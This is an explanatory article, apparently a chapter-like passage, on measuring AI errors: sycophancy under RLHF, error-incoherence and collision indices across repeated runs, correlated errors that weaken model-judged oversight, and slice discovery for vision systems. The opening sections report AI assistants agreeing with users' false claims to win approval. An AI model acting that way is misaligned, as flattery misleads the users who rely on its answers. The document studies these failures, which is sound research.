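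Many sycophantic errors are removable, because the same model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the assistants could all name the author of a famous poem, but they often went along with a user who credited it to someone else. They had the information they needed, unlike a model guessing a birthday that never appeared in its training data.

If raters prefer a false answer to a true one, though, a model cannot give the true answer without losing some approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

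Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, then using those scores to choose answers. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The original reward model ranked a sycophantic answer highest for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

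Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This change subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example with 55% of raters, that amount equals the lead of 0.2, so the model agrees as often as it did before training. At β = 20, subtracting 0.4 instead would reduce agreement from 50% to about 2%.

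The penalty is difficult to apply because it has to target only agreement with false claims. If raters also prefer agreement in 55% of pairs when the user is right, a blanket penalty of 0.4 would make the model contradict 98% of correct users. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy, but they leave open how much of RLHF's other benefits such a correction preserves.

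Some models have near-zero rates, which suggests that large reductions are possible but doesn't prove that they had no downside. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure doesn't count unwarranted disagreement, so a model that challenged every claim would also score zero. A fair test would include users who are right, just as a test of refusals needs harmless requests. On the present evidence, the conflict between accuracy and approval comes mainly from how developers define the reward, although a better reward is harder to build when raters can't recognise the truth.

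### Why satisfaction scores miss it

Suppose two chatbots differ only in the 10% of conversations where the user is mistaken. One corrects the user and the other agrees. Users who compare them split evenly on the other 90% of conversations, but prefer the agreeable chatbot 55% of the time when the user is mistaken. The agreeable chatbot wins 50.5% of the votes overall, although it is wrong in an additional 10% of conversations. A larger trial would only make this result more certain. The satisfaction score can't reveal the error because agreeing with mistaken users raises the score.

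Experiments with people support this. In Cheng (2025), an earlier version of the *Science* study, participants who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. One of the researchers said in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) that making the answers more neutral in tone didn't change the results.

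OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o. Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. It has since called that decision wrong and said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over such problems even when user trials look good.

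## What repeated runs and agreement between models reveal

User ratings can't expose errors that users like. A tester can check for errors without ratings or an answer key by asking a model the same question many times, or by asking a second model, and comparing the answers. Disagreement is a warning that something is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret because a model can repeat a mistake and two models can make the same one.

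### Thirty answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and is right 27 times. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the average score is 0.9 and the ideal is 1. Measured as squared distance from the ideal, the error splits into the same two parts as the kitchen scale's:

total error = 3/30 = 0.1

bias squared = (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

variance = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

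Variance makes up 90% of the error, and a user who takes the most common of several answers will nearly always be right. If the model gave the same wrong answer all 30 times, the variance would be zero and all the error would be bias.

If a model makes a particular mistake in one run out of ten, a tester who does five runs has a 59% chance of never seeing it. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%.

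### Longer reasoning and random failure

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (January 2026) asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means every error repeats, and a value of 1 means all of the error comes from variance.

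The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix 500 real software problems and unit tests check the result. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each run three times, so the variation between samples reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

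On all of these tasks, failures were more random when the models reasoned for longer. Questions that took more reasoning on average had higher error-incoherence, but those questions are also harder. So Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

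A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and averaging several answers lowered it much more. With 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But where training objectives are badly specified, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. A chatbot that learns to agree with its users would be an example of such bias.

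### A problem with the measure

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that error-incoherence can give odd results. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of error. When each run gives a single answer, their ratio for one question is approximately

(1 − share of runs with the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs with the right answer).

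If the most common answer is the right one, the top and bottom are equal and the ratio is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. Three hypothetical models on a four-option question show the effect:

| Right answer | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% on one option | 1 |
| 10% | 90% on one option | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |
| 10% | 40%, 25% and 25% | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 |

The models in the first two rows are equally steady, since each gives its usual answer 90% of the time. But the one that is usually right gets the highest possible incoherence score, and the one that is usually wrong gets a low score. The squared version, which Hägele and colleagues used for the coding tasks, has a similar problem. If a model's code passes a unit test in a fraction q of runs, the variance is q(1 − q) and the error is 1 − q, so their ratio is q. It would be 0.9 for a model that passes 90%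 of the time and 0.1 for one that passes 10%.

The ratio describes the errors correctly, but it doesn't measure how erratic the model is. The model that is right 90% of the time errs only when it departs from its usual answer, so a majority vote would remove its errors.

Pooling errors across many questions can make a better model look more erratic. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them, is right seven times out of ten on 20, and is always right on the rest. It makes 460 errors, of which 60 are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence, the share of errors that are departures, is 0.13. A stronger model is always wrong on 5 questions, right nine times out of ten on 20, and always right on the rest. It makes 70 errors, of which 20 are departures, so its error-incoherence is 0.29. That is more than twice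 the weak model's figure, although the stronger model makes only a third as many random errors.

Graham and colleagues found this pattern in real data from three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They also calculated four other measures from the same kind of data: the spread of the answers, how often two runs disagree, how often a run departs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The results on GPQA were the same. So the claim that larger models behave more erratically on hard questions doesn't hold, at least for these families.

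The finding about longer reasoning is better supported. Graham and colleagues re-measured only the effect of size. The ratio rose on questions with longer reasoning, even though accuracy was lower on those questions, which should have pushed the ratio down. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers differed in meaning, without reference to a right answer, and these differences also grew with reasoning length. Nobody seems to have compared long and short runs using the four other measures, which would still be worth doing.

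A model's answers can also vary without the model being at fault, because the question has several reasonable readings or the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. So on clear questions, current models mostly stick to one position, whether or not it is right.

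### Do the wrong answers coincide?

The outcome of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model answers a question eight times and is right three times, the right answer wins if the five wrong answers are all different but loses if they are all the same.

The collision index measures this. It is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

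C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Six wrong answers split 5 and 1 give (5 × 4 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 0.67. If they split 2, 2 and 2, the index is 3 × 2/30 = 0.2. Right answers don't enter the formula, but the index needs at least two wrong answers to a question.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used the index to study what reasoning does to errors. Most comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models involve different training data and different sizes. Qwen3 avoids this because a user can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the model. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on five tests, with eight answers per problem. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics problems with open answers, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro offer four and up to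 ten options. The smaller version gave these results, where "mostly wrong" is the share of problems with three or fewer right answers out of eight:

| Test | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
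| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (five tests, each at two sizes), by a median of 0.13. Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be strong evidence, so the main evidence for an effect is that all ten were increases. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of ten increases would be about one in 1,000, though the comparisons aren't fully independent.

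Reasoning may raise the index by solving the easier problems and leaving a different set of errors behind. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. A preference for a certain letter, such as "C", can't easily explain the rise on the multiple-choice tests, because the model and the options were the same with and without reasoning.

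Reasoning concentrates errors, which should make voting less useful, but it also leaves fewer errors. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems that models mostly answered wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning. The two effects roughly cancel. When Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

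Agreement between runs also remained a useful sign of correctness, though somewhat less so with reasoning on. On the four tests other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for the smaller model was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that the model seemed more confident about, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, test and model was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

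### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to a question, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

Semantic entropy, a popular way to detect errors, groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of a mistake. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. The low AUROC almost follows from the definition, because a wrong answer that never varies gets the best possible consistency score, so no right answer can rank above it.

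More surprisingly, methods that don't rely on repetition also did worse on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues used the probability the model gave to its own words, the AUROC fell from 0.82 for inconsistent errors to 0.63 for self-consistent ones. When they asked the model whether its answer was true, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The best method was a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity, and its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors therefore seem to resemble right answers even in the model's internal activity.

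Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. These models date from 2024 and the questions were short and factual, so the rates may differ for current systems.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested stronger models on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Six frontier reasoning models and two small ones answered each question five times. Ku reports that the frontier models repeated their few errors on all five samples, and calls those errors deterministic. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, voting changed nothing for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1, but it corrected two of Claude Opus 4's five errors, so at least those two weren't deterministic.

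The results from a larger set of 1,037 older questions fit the description less well. The numbers below are calculated from the published accuracies and the counts of changed answers:

| Model | Errors in first answer | Corrected by voting | New errors from voting | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 | 21 |
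| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 428 | 98 | 58 | 388 |

GPT-5 got 28 questions wrong on its first answer, but voting across repeated attempts corrected nearly two thirds of these errors because it got those questions right in most of its other attempts. Ku regards the resulting rise in accuracy of 1.7 percentage points as negligible, but only 2.7 points were available to gain. Voting corrected only 23% of the small distilled model's errors, although that model changed its answers far more often. The term "deterministic" fits the 10 errors that GPT-5 still made after voting better than it fits the original 28.

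### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning is associated with random failures, while Althoubi found that it makes errors coincide. These findings conflict partly because the studies use different measures. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, six times correctly and twice with the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence is 1, because every error departs from its usual answer. Its collision index is also 1, because the two wrong answers match. It has no self-consistent error under Tan and colleagues' definition.

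The studies also compared different things. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, whereas the main result of Hägele and colleagues concerns runs that happened to be long. A long run may be a symptom of difficulty, for instance when the model tries several approaches without settling on one. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence mostly fell a little, which is more consistent with Althoubi's result. Althoubi also cites Ghosal and colleagues, who found that forcing a model to think past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. So letting a model reason probably makes its answers more uniform up to a point, but an unusually long run is a reason to check the answer.

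How much repeated runs differ also depends on the type of task. A model that has learned a wrong fact can repeat it in every short answer. In SWE-bench, a model can exchange up to 250 messages with its environment, and a small early difference can lead to quite different code. Hägele and colleagues expect such variation to build up unless something corrects it. Voting across attempts is also harder in such tasks, because an agent often can't undo what it did in the first attempt.

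Rerunning short questions will expose many of a strong model's occasional errors, but not the errors that remain after a vote. The consistency scores in some agent metrics have the same limitation.

### A second model as a check

Comparing two models' answers catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions, and if they picked wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer to about 13. But suppose the same questions are hard for both, so that both are wrong on 120 and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, or 72 questions. Disagreement would then expose 128 of the first model's 200 errors and miss the other 36%.

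*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using results from two public leaderboards and a test on résumés. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

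Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Buying models from two suppliers may therefore not ensure that their errors are independent.

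Flawed test questions probably cause some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Such questions could also exaggerate how much agreement rises with accuracy. A very accurate model makes few real mistakes, so faulty answer keys account for a larger share of its apparent ones, and other accurate models will give the same answers to those questions.

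Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.) The comparison covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*, and mistakes became more similar as capability increased.

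### When one model grades another

Shared errors distort the grades when a model serves as a judge. A judge without an answer key tends to accept answers that match its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, with 55 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15, the judge accepts 55 + 9 = 64 answers, four more than the weaker model got right. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90, with 78 that both get right and 8 that both get wrong. If it and the judge also give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts about 83 answers, seven fewer than the stronger model got right.

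Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM when they used leading models' responses as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67%, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

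Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers' rankings were independent, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But the result shows that choosing models independently protects applicants from being rejected everywhere much less than independent rankings would.

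Most of these comparisons involve models from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and reports. Despite the title, the models answered questions and didn't grade anyone. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or translating it, and produced three variants for each kind of change. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers agreed:

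| Consistency across variants | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. A company that accepted only consistent answers would therefore reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would still accept 60% of all the errors, because most answers were consistent. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

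The two models also shared consistent errors on 159 of 4,264 items, when independent errors would have produced about 45. That estimate assumes all questions are equally hard, and difficult questions would cause some overlap by themselves, though the result is the same for the user. The overall figures also combine different kinds of change. One kind reversed the meaning of the question, so that a different answer became correct, and a model that repeated its answer may just have missed the reversal. When the researchers varied only the instructions for reasoning, 70% of the consistent errors were identical every time.

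### Consistency and known medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found a case where choosing the more consistent of two models could backfire, even if consistent answers are more often right. They define self-consistency as a model's agreement with its own earlier work. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to solve the new question. They ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared the scores with how often each model repeated known medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

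Models with higher self-consistency made more of the known mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. On a self-consistency scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), an increase of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (coefficient 1.116; e^0.1116 = 1.12).

The relationship held only across models. Within one model, the coefficient was 0.147 with a standard error of 0.334, which is indistinguishable from zero. A hospital therefore couldn't use the scores to find the medical topics where its chosen model is weakest.

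Ten models are also few for a cross-model comparison, and leaving out one of the twelve tests weakened the result considerably. That test checks whether a model approves an answer whose reasoning is incomplete. A general tendency to say yes could raise a model's self-consistency without real understanding, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two. The study is a reason not to treat consistency as evidence of safety when choosing between models, but because it is observational, it gives no reason to think that making a model less consistent would make it safer.

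### Reading a second model's internal activity

Tan and colleagues propose a partial remedy for self-consistent errors. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's internal activity. The final error score is a weighted average of this probe and one trained on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe).

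They choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of answers. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on trivia questions instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

The method works because the two models' consistent errors only partly overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% agreement on HELM, which was measured only on questions that both models got wrong, in a test with three wrong options per question. The 9.6% figure also includes questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently, and the answers were free text.

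The larger verifier helped more than the small one. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. The large Llama's probe reached 0.874 alone, so most of the larger gain may come from using a more capable model rather than from combining the two models.

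At an AUROC of 0.87, when a right answer is paired with a self-consistent error, the right answer still scores as more likely to be wrong 13% of the time. Training the probes also requires answers already marked right or wrong, and access to the verifier's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely give. An open model can verify a closed model's answers, but if the mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike, the verifier will miss more of the closed model's errors.

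## Finding the kinds of input on which a system fails

To learn that handwriting is the problem, the invoice company has to compare error rates between kinds of input. Comparing answers across runs or models can only cast doubt on individual answers.

### Splitting the test set by a known feature

The simplest method is to split a test set with known correct answers by some recorded feature of each input, such as the scanner that took an X-ray, and calculate the error rate for each group, or slice.

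An average error rate can hide a slice of inputs on which a system fails often. Suppose a system fails on 40% of a slice that makes up 2% of its inputs, and on 5% of everything else. Its total error rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%, compared with 5.0% if it handled the slice as well as everything else. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the total is about 0.7 percentage points, so a developer couldn't reliably tell these two systems apart by their totals.

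The same test contains about 20 inputs from the slice, and the system fails on about eight of them, which anyone who looks at the slice separately will notice. Small slices are worth checking this way because a system fitted to do well on average tends to do better on the most common kinds of input.

### Small slices and many slices

If the true error rate in a slice is r, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 cases is (1 − r)²⁰. For a rate of 40%, that is about one in 27,000, so a clean result practically rules out a failure rate that high. For a rate of 10%, the chance is still 12%. It falls to 5% at a rate of 13.9%, so a tester who sees no errors in 20 cases can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%.

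Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. A random test set would need about 15,000 inputs to contain 300 from a slice that makes up 2% of inputs, so collecting inputs directly from the slice is usually less work.

Testing many slices causes false alarms. If a system does equally well on 200 slices, a test of each one at the 5% level will still flag about ten. (Very small slices produce somewhat fewer false alarms, because errors come in whole numbers.) The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each slice has to reach the 0.025% level. The next table shows what this costs when every slice has 20 cases and the normal error rate is 5%:

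| Test | Errors needed to flag a slice | Chance of flagging a slice that fails 20% of the time | Chance if it fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each slice | 4 of 20 | 59% | 98% |
| 5% level across all 200 | 7 of 20 | 9% | 75% |

The correction makes it hard to detect a moderately bad slice. If new data are easy to get, the tester can instead run the lenient test first, then repeat it on a fresh sample from each flagged slice. On average, about one in twenty false alarms would be flagged again.

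### Slices that nobody recorded

Models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. They then often miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain and may not have been treated yet. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses this example to explain why splitting data by recorded features isn't enough to find such errors. Many X-ray datasets don't record whether the image shows a drain.

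Slice discovery methods automatically look for groups of inputs on which a system fails. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that all of a system's errors would be easy to list, but that nobody could tell from the list which other inputs may cause errors. The errors in a group must also share a feature that a person can recognise.

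The best-known method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced for images, medical images and time series. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model, such as CLIP for ordinary photos, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The same model can embed text, and an image and a phrase that fits it get similar numbers.
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, similar right answers and similar predictions. Photos of racing cars that the classifier failed to recognise as cars could form one cluster. Because the algorithm treats the right answer and the prediction as separate variables, it tends to keep missed cars apart from false detections.
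3. **Describe.** Domino looks for the phrases whose embeddings are closest to the cluster and offers them as a description.

When the researchers ran Domino on a standard image classifier, the results suggested that the classifier had trouble with racing cars and with photos taken from inside a car. Stanford AI Lab notes that trouble with racing cars would matter a lot to a sports broadcaster, while a self-driving car company might not care about errors on photos taken from inside a car.

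Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so it is hard to know how many slices a method misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test settings in which they made a classifier fail on a known slice, for example by removing training images so that it learned a misleading association. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In 35% of settings, its description matched the slice's name exactly.

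Methods that used joint embeddings of images and text did at least 15 percentage points better than those that used the classifier's own internal activity, measured by the share of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to the slice. A classifier that fails to notice that a chest drain is absent may not keep the information a tester needs to group its errors.

Embeddings from other models can have the same defect. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that these embeddings often suppress the irregularities that cause failures, such as subtle differences in how a machine acquired the image. Two X-rays of similar lungs may get similar embeddings even if only one has the kind of noise that confuses the classifier. Clustering then can't separate them, and hospital records may not mention the noise either.

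### Searching for errors that are close together

Domino and similar methods rely on clustering to produce slices with a common theme. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, instead measure how closely related the inputs in a slice are, and search directly for a slice with both closely related inputs and high error.

They first find each input's k nearest neighbours by embedding. If j is one of the nearest neighbours of i, then qᵢⱼ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The manifold compactness of a slice S with |S| members is

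MC(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs in the slice. This is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. For example, four photos with two nearest neighbours each have eight links. If six of those lead to other photos in the slice, its compactness is 6/4 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2.

The algorithm, called MCSD, gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

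Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣΣ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ.

Here lᵢ is the system's loss on the input, a measure of how wrong it was, and λ determines how much closeness counts. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. If λ is 0.5, an isolated error with a loss of 2 would add 2 to the sum, while a correctly handled input with a loss of 0.1 and five links with members of the slice would add 0.1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.6. The slice can therefore include some successes if they resemble the failures.

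Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 public settings from the Domino benchmark. These are the shares of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to the planted slice:

| Type of planted slice | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading association | 26% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| Rare kind of object | 18% | 29% | 53% | 61% |
| Noisy labels | 29% | 43% | 52% | 61% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weaker evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. Even with MCSD, about four or five of the ten top-ranked images didn't belong to the slice.

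It produced plausible slices on unaltered real data. A model that detects blond hair was 76% accurate on people who have it and 34% accurate on the slice, where the sampled photos all showed men. A system that finds pedestrians in driving scenes had a standard detection score of 71 overall and 54 on its slice, where the sampled images were all taken at night. A filter for toxic comments caught 61% of them overall and 25% in its slice. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe the comments in that slice, then checked for themselves that most had a positive attitude to minority groups. The filter seems to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic.

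### When one image contains several errors

Most slice discovery methods assign one error to each image. This doesn't suit systems that have to locate several objects, according to *GH-ESD* (2025). If a system finds nine cars in a street scene but misses the only pedestrian, it has found 90% of the objects, so a method that scores the whole image may group the scene with the successes.

Medical segmentation systems, which trace the outline of an organ or tumour, also need an adapted method. In *SEG4SEG* (2026), Weng, Petersen and colleagues classified the possible sources of systematic error in these systems, then tested whether slice discovery could find them without hand-labelled groups. They used four types of failure that they had created under controlled conditions and two real ones. The real ones are valuable because researchers can only create failures they have already thought of.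 The adapted methods identified systematic errors.

Researchers also have to decide how narrow a slice should be. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours slices whose members share the same specific weakness, even if this divides a larger group. For example, it favours separate slices for young blond men and blond men with rosy cheeks over one slice for all blond men. Narrow slices can make the cause of the errors clearer, but each one contains fewer cases, so it is harder to confirm that the system does worse on it.

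### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice discovery method usually ends with a person looking at a set of images and trying to say what is wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

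The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than its usual accuracy for the object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to check. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

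A clear theme didn't make a description more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods favour errors when they choose images. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether at dusk or at any other time. It would miss about 60 of 200 dusk photos, and a method could pick 20 of those misses to form a slice with an obvious theme and an error rate of 100%. A developer might then spend money collecting more dusk photos, even though the model does no worse at dusk.

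People also disagreed about what the photos had in common. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The study was small and used students and ordinary photos, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to check any description on new images before acting on it.

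### Weakness profiles for language models

Benchmarks for language models also combine many kinds of question into one score. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and presents a method for finding such differences automatically.

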